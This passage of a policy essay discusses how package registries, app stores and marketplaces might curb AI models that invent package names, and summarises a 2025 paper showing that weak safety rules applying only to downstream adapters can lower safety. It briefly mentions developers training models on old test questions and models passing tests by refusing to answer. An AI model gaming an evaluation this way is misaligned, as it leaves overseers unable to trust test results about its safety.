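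**Blocks that expire.** A registry could block a name for a year, tell the developers whose models invent it, and then let anyone register it. The deadline is meant to work like the one security researchers often give software makers before publishing a flaw. But most of the people at risk when the block ends would be users, who had no part in missing the deadline. Attackers could wait for that date, and old copies of open models would still be giving the name. If the developer bears little of the harm, the threat also fails to prompt a fix. In the calculation, it raises the harm from $4 million to $20 million, and the developer still makes no effort.

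An expiry date is better used to prompt a review than to punish developers. Registries don't want to keep useful names from honest projects forever, so they could review each blocked name once a year and release it when models have stopped inventing it and people have stopped trying to install it. Developers who fixed their models would then help to free up names, while names that models still invent would stay blocked to protect users.

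App stores, marketplaces for coding tools and cloud companies that offer other firms' models can refuse to carry a product that fails a test. The developer would then lose customers, so it has a reason to fix the product whatever its share of the costs of failures. Apple's rejection of Grok's update suggests that such a threat can work.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a theoretical model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, another company adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. In this model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the company adapting the system can make the final product less safe.

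In an example based on the simplest version of their model, each company earns $1 million for every unit of safety in the final product and pays $n² million to add n units.

1. Without a rule, each company adds half a unit, and the product has 1.0 units of safety. The developer earns $1 million, spends $0.25 million and keeps $0.75 million.
2. A new rule requires the second company to bring the product up to 0.9 units.
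3. The developer now adds nothing, because the second company has to reach 0.9 anyway. The developer keeps $0.9 million.
4. The second company adds all 0.9 units at a cost of $0.81 million and keeps only $0.09 million. The product is less safe than before.

In a more detailed example with three kinds of application, Laufer and colleagues find that a rule for the second company alone reduces safety in two of them, while a combination of rules for both companies improves it. They have no data on real companies, and their model assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that the companies share revenue. It therefore fits application makers better than registries, which have no revenue-sharing deal with developers. The rule for the second company reduces safety only if the developer would have invested something in safety without it, just as a defence has nothing to weaken when a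 developer's cost share is 5%.

A marketplace that wants to reduce invented names should therefore test whether a coding agent checks names before installing them and also limit how often the underlying model invents them. The model test would need new questions each time, because developers could train their models on old ones, and it would have to count refusals so that a model couldn't pass by declining to answer. Small open models might fail the test, but people could still download them elsewhere, so registries would need to keep blocking the names those models invent.
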